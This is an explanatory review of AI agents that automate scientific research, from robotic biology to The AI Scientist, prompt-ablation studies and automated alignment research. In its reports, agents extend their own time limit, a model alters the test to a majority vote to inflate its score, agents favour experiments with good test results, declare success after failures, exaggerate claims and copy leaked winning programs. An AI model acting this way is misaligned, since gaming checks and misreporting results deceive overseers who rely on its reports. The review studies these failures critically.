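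Biology begins to resemble program search when people narrow the question and robots make tests cheap. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project in which GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients for producing a protein and a robotic laboratory tested them. After two months and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of the protein was about 40% below an earlier benchmark. The model could learn from many failures because the goal was a single number.

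A limited set of hypotheses may not contain the right answer. The yeast system relied on the assumption that a nutrient acts by building up inside the cell, which did not happen in several experiments. In the gene-transfer case, the experts' belief about where tails come from had ruled out the correct explanation.

### Laboratory knowledge as written skills

Much of what makes an experiment work never appears in a paper. A biologist learns from practice how healthy cells look or which step tends to go wrong. Google DeepMind argues that language models lack this tacit knowledge because they learn mostly from what people have written down. It proposes agent skills as a remedy. These are often plain text files that tell an agent how to do a task and what to produce. Scientists can share them, and they are much easier to write than a new scaffold. Google DeepMind also notes that early scaffolds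 often worked badly with other systems or with later models.

*PRAXIS* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives biology agents a similar memory, containing rules, skills, and examples of successful and failed work. The failed cases are especially useful to record because papers seldom report them. However, the work in *PRAXIS* is computational, so it does not show whether written advice can replace experience at the bench.

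Whether a skill counts as protocol depends on its content. Robin's researchers let their eye cells fill the dish, then left them for another seven days without changing the liquid, until they looked like mature cells. A skill file telling an agent to do this would be protocol, because it would fix a step in advance. A file that only described what mature cells look like would leave the agent to decide when to start, and would be more like a textbook. In both cases people supply the knowledge, so the base model does not deserve all the credit for a success that depends on it. The agent deserves more of the credit if it writes the file itself after a failed experiment.

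Robin already relied on written expertise of this kind. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Finch depends heavily on prompts from specialists to analyse data reliably, and that Robin's experimental plans are not detailed enough for a laboratory to follow directly. Neither the Robin preprint nor the yeast paper measures how much such instructions matter.

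## The AI Scientist with and without templates

Machine learning experiments run entirely on computers, so software can carry out a whole study, from the idea to the finished paper. Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, developed The AI Scientist with university researchers to do this. The 2024 version modified experiment code that people had written, and the 2025 version wrote its own.

### Working from a template

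Each template for the first version reproduced a small training run of a well-known method, such as training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model read the template's code and proposed changes that might make an interesting study. For each idea, it wrote a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and rated the idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searched Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for up to ten rounds and dropped ideas too close to published work.

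A coding assistant called Aider edited the template and ran up to five experiments in sequence, each for at most two hours. If the code crashed, Aider received the error message and could try up to four repairs. The model took notes on the results and used them to write a conference-style paper section by section, searching again for work to cite. Finally, a language model acting as an automated reviewer graded the paper.

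Sakana AI put the cost at about $15 per paper and listed serious flaws in the system. It could implement an idea wrongly, compare it unfairly with the original code or misjudge which of two numbers was larger. When one experiment ran out of time, the system tried to extend its own time limit instead of making the code faster. Beel, Kan and Baumgart evaluated the system independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). According to *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), they found that its literature review was weak and its experiments often failed.

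These failures occurred even though the template gave the model working code, data and a way to measure the result. The template also kept the model's ideas close to the existing code, and someone had to write a new template for every topic.

### What the model took over

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, removed the template. The second version starts with a short research proposal, before any code exists, and searches the literature while it develops the idea. The model then writes the experiment from scratch in four stages:

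1. **Preliminary investigation.** The model builds a minimal prototype. The stage ends when the prototype runs.
2. **Tuning.** The model adjusts settings such as the learning rate until training is stable and the code runs on at least two datasets.
3. **Main research.** The model tests its hypothesis until the computing budget for the stage runs out.
4. **Ablations.** The model runs ablations on its method, again until the budget runs out.

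Each stage is a tree search. Each node is one version of the experiment, with its code, results and figures. The software runs the code and marks the node as buggy if the code crashes. If the code runs, a model that can read images checks the figures, and a problem such as a missing label also makes the node buggy. The software then extends several nodes at once. With a fixed probability, it picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise, a language model picks a promising node based on its results, how training went and the quality of its figures. At the end of the stage, a language model chooses the best node to start the next stage. The search resembles program search with an automatic score, except that a model's judgment replaces the score.

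The topic of one run was how to stop a neural network from relying on shortcuts, such as recognising a digit by its colour. The first program built a set of digits whose colours were correlated with their labels. Later programs fixed a crash, added photographs of faces and birds, and balanced the groups in the data. The ablations varied settings such as the length of a warm-up period.

| Part of the study | With a template | Without a template |
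|---|---|---|
| Broad topic | People | People |
| First working code | People | Model |
| Datasets | People | Model, with ten examples in its prompt |
| Order of the work | Model, up to five experiments in sequence | Model, within four stages that people defined |
| Which experiment to build on | Always the latest | Model |

The model therefore had to build a working experiment itself. *ASI-Bench* (2026) suggests that this is the hardest part to hand over. It tested 18 pairings of agent and model on 60 research tasks with varying amounts of human guidance. Agents without detailed instructions scored 29.10 when they were given the method and 26.62 when they were not, a drop of only 2.48 points. The main difficulty was turning a method into a complete research procedure, which a template provides.

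Comparing the two versions of The AI Scientist does not isolate the effect of the template. The second version loosened the protocol by removing the template, but it also used newer models and a much larger scaffold, with added stages, a tree search and figure checks.

### Three papers in peer review

The researchers tested the second version at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, invited work on the limitations of deep learning, including negative results. Its organisers agreed to include three AI-generated papers among 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some papers were AI-generated but not which ones.

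The system generated about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme. The researchers then changed the prompt to favour real-world applications and obtained about twenty more. They chose three ideas, ran the system several times on each and submitted the best paper for each idea. Nobody edited the ideas, code or text. Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* lists the reviewers' scores:

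| Subject of the paper | Scores out of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Detecting crop pests | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
| Errors in training labels | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

The first paper scored above the average acceptance threshold and ranked in about the top 45% of submissions. The researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) notes that the organisers never carried out the final review, in which they could still have rejected it. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it.

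The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three AI-generated papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, at most one would be accepted about 22% of the time. One acceptance is therefore compatible with papers of average workshop quality, and also with weaker ones. The papers were also not typical of the system's output, because people chose the best of several runs, a form of best-of-k sampling. Yamada and colleagues say that they wanted to see whether at least one paper could pass, not how often the system succeeds.

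The accepted paper tested whether penalising large changes in a neural network's representation from one symbol to the next would help it handle new combinations of familiar parts. On artificial arithmetic problems, the penalty did not help and sometimes made training worse. A negative result suited this workshop, so the paper could be accepted even though its idea had failed. Sakana AI defends the choice of workshop by arguing that science needs places to publish negative results. Science does need them, but the choice makes the test easier for a system whose ideas often do not work.

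The researchers examined the code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. A network can answer the repeated questions from memory, so the test is a weaker measure of how well it handles new combinations. The paper also described the penalty unclearly, misinterpreted one of its graphs and credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors. The workshop reviewers mainly asked for a better justification of the idea and for tests on other networks and tasks.

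The researchers concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Lu and colleagues list the system's common failures as naive or underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations, a lack of rigour, experimental errors, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations.

### How good is the automated reviewer?

Three papers are too few to compare models, so Lu and colleagues used their automated reviewer. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and follows the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference. The model reviews each paper five times, and a further call combines the reviews into a score from 1 to 10 and a decision.

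The team compared the automated reviewer's decisions with ICLR's using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Random guessing gives 50%. The figures for human reviewers come from a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Share of rejected papers it accepts | Share of accepted papers it rejects |
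|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The 2025 decisions could not have been in o4-mini's training data, and its accuracy was only slightly lower on those papers. Lu and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer performs about as well as people. But the two err in opposite directions, with people rejecting many papers that the other committee accepted and the automated reviewer accepting about half of the papers that the conference rejected. On the earlier papers, a program that rejected everything would have matched the reviewer's plain accuracy of 65%.

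A lenient reviewer is a particular problem when most papers are weak. Suppose a conference would accept 10 of 100 papers. With the error rates for 2025, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of those 10 and 47 of the other 90.

It also reads only the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested The AI Scientist-v2 and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory, on working out a hidden rule for classifying sequences of coloured shapes. The task was invented for the study, so the models could not know it from their training. Neither system trained on the test data, but when choosing what to report, both favoured experiments with strong test results even if their other results were weak, which inflates the reported performance.

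Luo and colleagues then used a language model to look for such flaws. Its accuracy was 51%, close to chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it was given the system's logs and code. An automated reviewer that sees only the paper will probably miss many of these flaws, including overlaps between training and test data.

### Do better models write better papers?

Lu and colleagues used this reviewer to grade papers from about a dozen model versions, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5. Each point on their chart averages three papers from the template version or six from the template-free version. Scores rose with the model's release date, which explained about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). A trend this strong is very unlikely to be due to chance. Sakana AI calls it "a clear scaling law".

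Most of the scaffold stayed the same, so this is good evidence that newer models score higher in this system, but it is less certain that they do better science.

One reason is that the automated reviewer is also a language model. Newer models write more fluently and format papers better, and a reviewer that cannot inspect the code may give them higher scores for this. Even the papers from the most recent models received scores that only approached the borderline for workshop acceptance.

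Release date is also a crude measure of ability. Scaling laws usually relate performance to a measured quantity, such as the amount of computation or data used in training. Over these two years, models improved at coding, reasoning and writing at once, so the trend cannot show which improvement mattered. Plotting paper quality against separate measures of each skill would be more informative.

The study covered only machine learning, where experiments run on a computer and public code and datasets are plentiful. The trend is weak evidence about fields where even a better-planned experiment has to wait for cells to grow.

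The template-free system's average score also rose as its tree search ran more experiments, up to about 30 per paper. The comparison used 30 papers at each of four experiment budgets. The gain was less than one point on the ten-point scale, but it came without a better model, so the procedure also affects the score. Testing whether the tree itself helps would require comparing it with independent attempts given the same number of experiments.

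### What orchestration adds

Sakana AI's next system, *The Agentic Scientist* (October 2026), uses coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex for every step. Several workers pursue different hypotheses in parallel. In each cycle, one agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and a checklist for judging the work, and another runs the experiment. The workers share their conclusions through a common memory. At later stages, agents run ablations, write the paper and check its claims against the data.

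The developers say their ablations suggest that "reliable scientific autonomy" depends on this orchestration as well as on the base model. They tested parts of the orchestration on an automatically scored task, which was to improve a program that trains a small language model to solve mathematics problems. They also tested a separate tool that draws diagrams for the papers.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
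| Remove the memory shared by two workers | Slower progress, but no significant difference in the final best score |
| Use two workers instead of one | A score close to one worker's best in less than half the time |
| Use four workers | No further improvement |
| Remove the checks on diagrams | Overall quality fell from 37.5 to 31.8, where 50 means equal to human diagrams |

On the training task, the orchestration mainly saved time. Each arrangement had only three runs and the results varied a lot, so a moderate effect on the final score could have been missed. The diagram checks improved quality, but only in how a paper presents its method. None of these changes removed the checklists or the division between planning and experimenting, which seem the parts most likely to make research reliable.

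The system also compared three coding agents, each with a different base model, on the training task. All three used the same orchestration, so the comparison cannot show what the orchestration contributed, but it did show that the checklists had gaps. In two of three runs, Kimi K3 changed the program's testing to use a majority vote over several attempts instead of a single answer, which raised the score without improving the training. The instructions did not explicitly rule this out. Neither the automatic score nor the checklist caught the change, and the researchers found it by reading the code.

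In another case study, the choice of model seemed to have a large effect. The task was to improve a method that stores a long document in small changes to a language model's weights, so that it can answer questions without rereading the text. After 40 rounds of ideas, Claude Opus 5 reached 98.0% accuracy by making the stored information depend on the question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro levelled off below 50% under the same orchestration. However, the two models also ran in different coding tools, and one run of each is weak evidence.

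Newer models tended to score higher in the system's 70 research campaigns, but this does not settle the matter. The judge was again o4-mini, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.44 with how well each method performed on its task, so performance accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in score ranks.

In those campaigns, people also prepared all five tasks, including the starting code and the scoring program, which in effect brought the template back. The system can draft a task from a written description, but its developers say this may fail for larger problems.

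### Four attempts with little scaffold

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, instead used as little scaffold as they could. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled ideas, plans and evaluation, and their only tools were for reading, writing and listing files and searching the web. Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the papers. The process started from more than 135 published papers and arrived at four ideas.

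| Idea | Outcome | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agents without prior joint training | Failed during the experiment | Simplified the method; fell back on familiar code |
| Planning inside a learned model of an unpredictable world | Failed at evaluation | Simplified the method; poor experimental design |
| Training such a model with a different measure of error | Failed at evaluation | Simplified the method; fell back on familiar code |
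| Detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules | Published | Fell back on familiar code; lost track of earlier decisions |

Trehan and Chopra call the first problem implementation drift. In the planning project, the agent was supposed to combine a learned world model with a search over future actions. Training hit time limits after only 1% of its steps, and the agent switched to a much simpler standard method. Even if the new code ran, it would no longer have tested the idea. Something similar may have happened in Sakana AI's accepted workshop paper. The original plan included machine translation and established language tests, but the paper reported results only on artificial arithmetic.

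The agents also defaulted to what they had learned in training. One was told to search for the latest version of a software library, but it skipped the search and installed an old version. In another case, an agent went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below established results, which made any comparison meaningless.

The successful project, which did not require training a complex network, measured how much a chatbot's answers to the same prompt varied, in the hope that attacks would produce less consistent answers. The method failed because well-trained chatbots refuse dangerous requests in nearly the same words each time. The resulting paper, another negative result, appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. People still chose the ideas, stopped most of the failed experiments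 and toned down exaggerated claims.

Trehan and Chopra ran four projects without ablations, so we cannot tell whether the three that failed would have succeeded with a stronger scaffold. A template could have prevented some of the errors by supplying a working baseline and the right software versions. It would not have stopped the agents from declaring success after failed experiments, which Trehan and Chopra also observed.

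Exaggeration remains a problem with newer systems. A development version of *The Agentic Scientist* helped produce a paper that the artificial-life conference ALIFE accepted in 2026. Before submitting it, the researchers removed citations that did not support the text. They also changed a claim that one method "significantly exceeds" another, because the two had performed about equally well.

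## Does prescribing the scientific method help a model?

Some agents trust a broken baseline or declare success after a failed experiment. One possible remedy is a protocol that makes the model state a hypothesis, predict the result and explain its errors before it tries again. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built such a system and used it to write an algorithm for analysing DNA. Smith then removed parts of the system to see which had helped, and found that most had not improved at least the score the agents were optimising.

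### Finding the patterns that proteins bind

Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on and off by binding to short, characteristic DNA sequences called motifs. For instance, the plant protein VAL1 binds the sequence CATGCA, according to a tutorial on R-universe. Laboratories can find the regions of DNA that a protein occupies, but each region is much longer than the motif, and the motif varies slightly between regions. The task is to work out the motif from about 200 regions.

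Programs usually represent a motif as a table that gives the probability $p_i(x)$ of each letter x at each position i. They score a possible binding site of length w by comparing these probabilities with q(x), the letter's frequency in ordinary DNA:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{w}\log\frac{p_i(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

A good motif should give higher scores to real binding regions than to decoys, such as the same regions with their letters shuffled. AUROC, called AUC in the Co-Scientist ablations, is the fraction of real-decoy pairs in which the real region scores higher. Suppose three real regions score 9, 7 and 4, and two decoys score 5 and 2. The real region scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

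### The prescribed cycle

Smith's main agent, the Scientist, ran on GLM-4.7, a model from Z.ai. Before editing the algorithm, it had to write down a hypothesis, a predicted range for the AUROC, the mechanism, a result that would refute the hypothesis, and related earlier work. Separate software tested the new version on a few proteins and then on 15, and kept it only if the score improved. In the next iteration, the agent had to reconcile its prediction with the result. In one case it predicted that a change would raise the score for the protein CTCF by 0.01 to 0.02, but the score fell by 0.03. The agent concluded that its scoring method penalised long motifs.

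After seven to ten iterations without progress, a second agent took a turn. Smith named it after Thomas Kuhn, the historian who described how sciences change their basic assumptions. The agent did not see the experiment history. Its prompt contained an assumption to question and an idea from an unrelated field, such as how architects plan for structural failure.

The resulting algorithm, DALE, counts short sequences, picks promising ones and refines them into motifs. Counting and refinement are long-established techniques, though Smith believes that some of DALE's ways of choosing and ranking sequences are new. On 132 human transcription factors, DALE had a mean AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool from 2021, and it ran 11 times faster. The search that produced DALE used only 15 proteins, so it did not use at least 117 of the 132.

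The agent did have some help from STREME, the method it was compared with, because the feedback listed every protein for which the agent's motif and STREME's differed in length by more than two letters.

### Removing the steps

Smith then preregistered an ablation with ten conditions. Each condition had ten runs of 15 scored iterations, and all used GLM-4.7. The score came from a smaller test with 15 synthetic transcription factors, which served as a proxy for performance on real DNA.

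For comparison, Smith collected 202 attempts, each by a new agent with no earlier attempts to build on. Of these, 114 used the full scaffold's prompt and 88 used a prompt without the prescribed steps. A program repeatedly drew 15 attempts at random from one of the two sets and recorded the best score. These best scores averaged 0.846 for both sets.

| Procedure | Mean best score on the proxy | Tokens per run |
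|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 0.794 | 111 million |
| No scaffold | 0.846 | Not recorded |
| Minimal prompt | 0.890 | 6.9 million |
| Best of 15 independent attempts | About 0.846 | About 15 million |

"No scaffold" means the agent still worked in a loop with detailed feedback, but without the prescribed reasoning steps. The minimal prompt contained only the problem, instructions for submitting a solution, the baseline algorithm and the agent's last attempt.

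The full scaffold did worse than sampling and used about seven times as many tokens. Most of those tokens went to rereading its own records, and only about 2.5% went to explicit reasoning. Smith suspects that the rereading also limits the agent, because a prompt full of one approach makes the model more likely to repeat it. The data fit this explanation, since the full scaffold's runs improved by only 0.035 on average and their first scores correlated strongly with their best ones (0.89).

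Removing a single part gave a higher average each time: 0.843 without predictions, 0.849 without the notes on causes and 0.854 without reconciliation. But with ten runs per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.063 or more. All three gains are smaller than that, as is the 0.052 gap between no scaffold and the full scaffold. The minimal prompt beat the full scaffold by almost 0.1, which is above that threshold.

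The result also contradicted Smith's registered prediction that removing parts could not improve the score, so Smith reports it as exploratory. It needs a new experiment, preferably with another model and another task, before anyone treats it as a general rule.

### How well the agents predicted their results

Five conditions kept the step in which the agent predicted its score. Depending on the condition, 32% to 61% of results fell inside the predicted range, and 49% did with the full scaffold. In four of the five conditions, most of the results outside the range were worse than predicted. Predictions did not improve during a run, even though the agent could read its earlier errors.

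Predictions were right least often, 32% of the time, in the condition without reconciliation, yet that condition had the highest average score of the three that removed one reasoning step. Explaining past errors may have made the predictions more accurate without making the algorithms better. However, the percentages alone are a crude measure of skill, because an agent can always be right by predicting a very wide range.

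Overconfidence is common in other tasks too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents overestimated their own chance of success, and that seeing a finished solution did not help them judge whether it was correct. Smith concludes that a description of the problem and a history of past predictions are not enough for accurate forecasts. However, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites work in which records of past experiments improved models' predictions about changes to code.

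### The held-out test

Smith next scored 256 programs from the iterating agents and 197 of the independent attempts on real DNA from 53 transcription factors, with random stretches of the human genome as decoys. The agents had not optimised for this test. The minimal prompt's large lead disappeared:

| Source of the program | Best held-out AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 0.877 |
| Independent attempts | 0.876 |
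| Minimal prompt | 0.874 |

DALE scored about 0.868 under the same rules. The order of the top three is uninformative. There were 256 programs from iterating agents and 197 from independent attempts, so the best program overall would come from the iterating agents 57% of the time even if their programs were no better.

A simple model explains part of the lost lead. Suppose the proxy score S is the sum of an algorithm's real quality Q and an error E, which includes luck and any quirks of the 15 synthetic proteins. If Q and E are independent and normally distributed, and E averages zero, the expected quality of an algorithm with score s is

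$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S=s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\,(s-\mu),$$

where μ is the average score and the σ² terms are the variances of Q and E. If the two variances are equal, an algorithm that scores 0.10 above average is expected to be only 0.05 better. Choosing the highest score therefore favours programs with large errors. Smith found that this happened with independent attempts too, so iteration is not needed to cause it.

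A search can also make an algorithm worse by fitting it to the quirks of the proxy. In one run without the scaffold, the held-out AUROC rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the agent kept improving its proxy score. That run had the highest proxy score in the study, 1.019. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the proxy must have rewarded something besides AUROC, perhaps speed, since the system's feedback included a speed bonus.

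The near tie on the held-out test is between programs that Smith picked by their held-out scores, which a user of the system would not have. The best independent attempt had a proxy score of 0.802, well below the 0.846 expected from the best of fifteen, so anyone selecting by the proxy would probably have discarded it. The comparison shows that all three procedures can produce an algorithm of this quality, but not how often a user would end up with one.

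Other studies have met the same problem. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), the solution with the better internal validation score also did better on the real test in only 72.2% of paired comparisons. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a research system that uses separate datasets to guide the search, choose the final solution and test it, and hides the correct answers from its agents. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the agents also have no control over the final scoring. Its first experiment on recordings of Quran recitation could not distinguish better algorithms from memorised answers, so for a second one the experimenters set aside 107 recordings that only they could use for scoring.

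### Is automated research just sampling?

Smith concludes from this evidence that automated research is "sampling, selection, and remixing", and that agents' reasoning does not take them beyond what the model learned in training. That would be a reason to prefer evolutionary program search to systems that reason at length about each change.

The minimal prompt is the main difficulty for this view. With it, the agent still works in a loop, seeing its last attempt and trying to improve it, and it beat sampling on the proxy with fewer than half the tokens. This advantage is less certain than the average suggests, because the 95% interval for the minimal prompt's mean runs from 0.846 to 0.938, and the sampling result was 0.846. Smith also never collected independent attempts with the minimal prompt, so the prompt itself, rather than the loop, might explain the advantage. But the minimal-prompt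 runs started at about 0.77, close to the average independent attempt with the other prompts, so most of the gain probably came from iteration. The held-out test suggests, however, that much of the gain was specific to the proxy.

In a separate trial, prompts modelled on evolutionary search produced a program that scored 0.882 on the held-out test, higher than any independent attempt. Two other programs from the same set-up scored 0.805 and 0.702. One exceptional result among hundreds of scored programs is weak evidence for the method that produced it.

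Sampling does beat iteration in some other settings. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, gave models 216 competitive programming problems and up to $2 per problem. At equal cost, independent answers solved more problems than an agent that could run and debug its code. Their rule for a fixed budget is to choose the method with the highest value of

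$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c},$$

where p is the chance of success per attempt and c is the cost. Suppose a single answer succeeds 5% of the time and costs $0.10, and an agent succeeds 30% of the time and costs $1. The values are 0.51 and 0.36, so the single answers are the better buy, and ten of them have a 40% chance of at least one success. Dong and Shigida limit their conclusion to self-contained problems. In a large software project, an agent has to explore files and run tests before it can write a useful answer.

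In other work, independent sampling and iterative repair perform more similarly. *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the best of five independent attempts improved 101 of 150 test cases, compared with an average of 102.8 for an agent that diagnosed and repaired its work. Iteration can be more efficient when error messages are specific. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), models that repaired their code after reading the errors matched or beat independent sampling while using fewer tokens, except for the smallest model (8 billion parameters), which had trouble understanding the errors.

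### Better data or better reasoning?

The system's success may have another explanation. In the first phase, Smith's agent made 236 scored attempts and stalled at 0.664. Smith then replaced the test data, enforced the reasoning steps, restored detailed feedback that a script had been deleting, moved the evaluator out of the agent's reach and added the Kuhn agent. In the second phase, the score reached 0.846.

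These two numbers are not comparable because the first phase used 12 artificial motifs and a different measure of accuracy, while the second used AUROC on 15 real proteins. No one can separate the effects of the five changes, either. Smith attributes the same early rise, from 0.312 to 0.709 on a quick test, to different causes in different accounts: new ideas in the algorithm, the real data and stricter prompt, and the restored feedback.

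Since the reasoning steps showed no benefit in the ablation, the data and the evaluator are the more likely causes. An agent cannot make much progress against a score that measures the wrong thing. Smith suspects that detailed feedback was the most important change, but the ablation results are mixed. Replacing that feedback with a single number lowered the average from 0.846 to 0.811 without the scaffold and raised it from 0.794 to 0.832 with the scaffold. Both differences are too small to be conclusive with ten runs.

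An incident during the ablation showed why the evaluator needs protection. After a temporary data leak, two supposedly independent agents read the study's leaderboard and submitted identical copies of an earlier winning program. An audit found the copies, which would otherwise have made sampling look better than it was, and Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period.

Human input also made a large difference in Smith's second project, which predicted how mutations affect proteins. The system's score rose from 0.445 to 0.578 after Smith gave it the published predictions of five leading models. The agent decided how to combine the predictions, but Smith had recognised that they would be useful.

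### When prescribed steps help

Finding motifs is an optimisation task in which each attempt can be scored quickly. The agent can keep a change that improves the score without knowing why, so a correct hypothesis adds little. Prescribed reasoning should matter more when the task is to find the correct hypothesis.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game from psychology. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and must discover a hidden rule by proposing other triples and learning whether they fit. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" and tests 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" even if the rule is "increasing numbers". Testing 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake. Models often proposed triples that fit the rule they already suspected. For six models that reason at length before answering, instructions to consider opposites or an alternative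 rule raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

The same protocol can help one model, hinder another and make little difference to a third. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the models, improved only from 73% to 78%, or about four more games out of 80. When Qwen3-32B answered without its long reasoning, the instruction to track two rules lowered its success rate from 33% to 10%.

The content of a prescribed step also matters. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, choose 10,000 of 665,000 examples for training a model that answers questions about images. Each condition had three sessions of ten iterations each.

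| Instructions | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| State an observation, a hypothesis and the expected effect | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Adapt a published method | 34.0 | 34.9 |

Requiring a hypothesis raised the share of iterations justified by concrete evidence from 57% to 91%, but the mean score fell. Requiring the agent to adapt a published method pushed it away from small adjustments to its current approach. Its best solution selected examples on which the model made large errors and then dropped the most extreme ones, which were probably faulty. Three sessions are too few to establish a difference of 0.3 in the mean. The results also need a held-out test because the agents saw the benchmark scores after every iteration.

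*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) defends explicit hypotheses. It reports, from reading the run records of a system called Arbor, that early experiments test broad ideas and later ones find their limits, and it interprets this as a deepening understanding of the task. Smith's experiment is a reason for caution about such records, because independent attempts also produce a steadily rising curve if the software always keeps the best score so far.

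Prescribed steps may still be useful if they let people check the work. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a registry in which an agent records each hypothesis with its probability of being true. The agent can change this probability only by attaching evidence, and it can declare a hypothesis supported only if the probability is at least 0.8. On questions about crystal structures, an ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its research steps on tests and never recorded a change of belief. Stronger models used the registry more fully. GPT-5.5 averaged 14.7 hypotheses per run, compared with 4.0 for GPT-4.1.

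The study did not measure whether the registry led to better answers, and the agent judged its own evidence. Every hypothesis it initially rated above 0.7 ended up supported. Either those ratings were well founded or, as Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge, the agent did not test those hypotheses severely enough.

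## Automated alignment researchers without a set workflow

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested agents that chose their own steps in research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the first study, from April, the agents decided what to try and in what order, but people had chosen the problem, the data and the score.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

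People can correct today's models because they can often tell a good answer from a bad one. This gets harder if models become more capable than the people judging them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues proposed a way to study this problem before it arises. A small model stands in for the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, making many mistakes. The researchers then train a larger, more capable model on those labels and test whether it does better than the small one.

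Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak score}}.$$

The weak score is the small model's accuracy. The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and the result is its accuracy after training on the small model's labels. If the weak score is 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the result is 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. EleutherAI points out that a large model that copied the small model perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0.

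In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. In the example above, that would be an accuracy of 64.6%.

They then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, the code for the earlier methods and tools for training models. The agents shared a forum and a code store, and a server returned the PGR of anything they submitted. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

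The comparison favours the agents. They could invent new methods and had more total working time, while the two researchers tuned existing methods. The agents could also request scores on the test data as often as they liked, so their 0.97 partly comes from choosing among many noisy scores. Selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but new data is needed to measure how much of it is real.

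### One of the agents' methods

One method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust each of the teacher's labels and corrects the doubtful ones:

1. Before any training, a program asks the large model which of two answers is better. It words the question in several ways and swaps the order of the answers, because a model may favour whichever comes first. This gives a starting probability that answer A is better.
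2. A statistical model estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples. It uses the teacher's confidence, the strength and stability of the large model's preference, and whether the two models agree.
3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the starting probability with the teacher's label.
4. The program trains the large model on the corrected labels. It then uses the trained model to estimate the teacher's errors again, corrects the labels again and repeats the training.

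Suppose the large model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples. The chance that A is better is then

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61,$$

so the corrected label leans towards A. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the chance would be only 0.21 and the label would stay with B.

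Statisticians have corrected for unreliable raters in similar ways for decades. The agent's contribution was to adapt the idea to this problem and find useful signs of a bad label.

A simpler method trained the student first on the half of the labels about which the teacher was most confident, then more gently on all of them. It reached a PGR of 0.68. Training on confident labels was also one of the four methods the researchers had tuned, and none of those exceeded 0.23. A small change to a known method apparently improved PGR a lot on this dataset.

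### Broad directions and fixed steps

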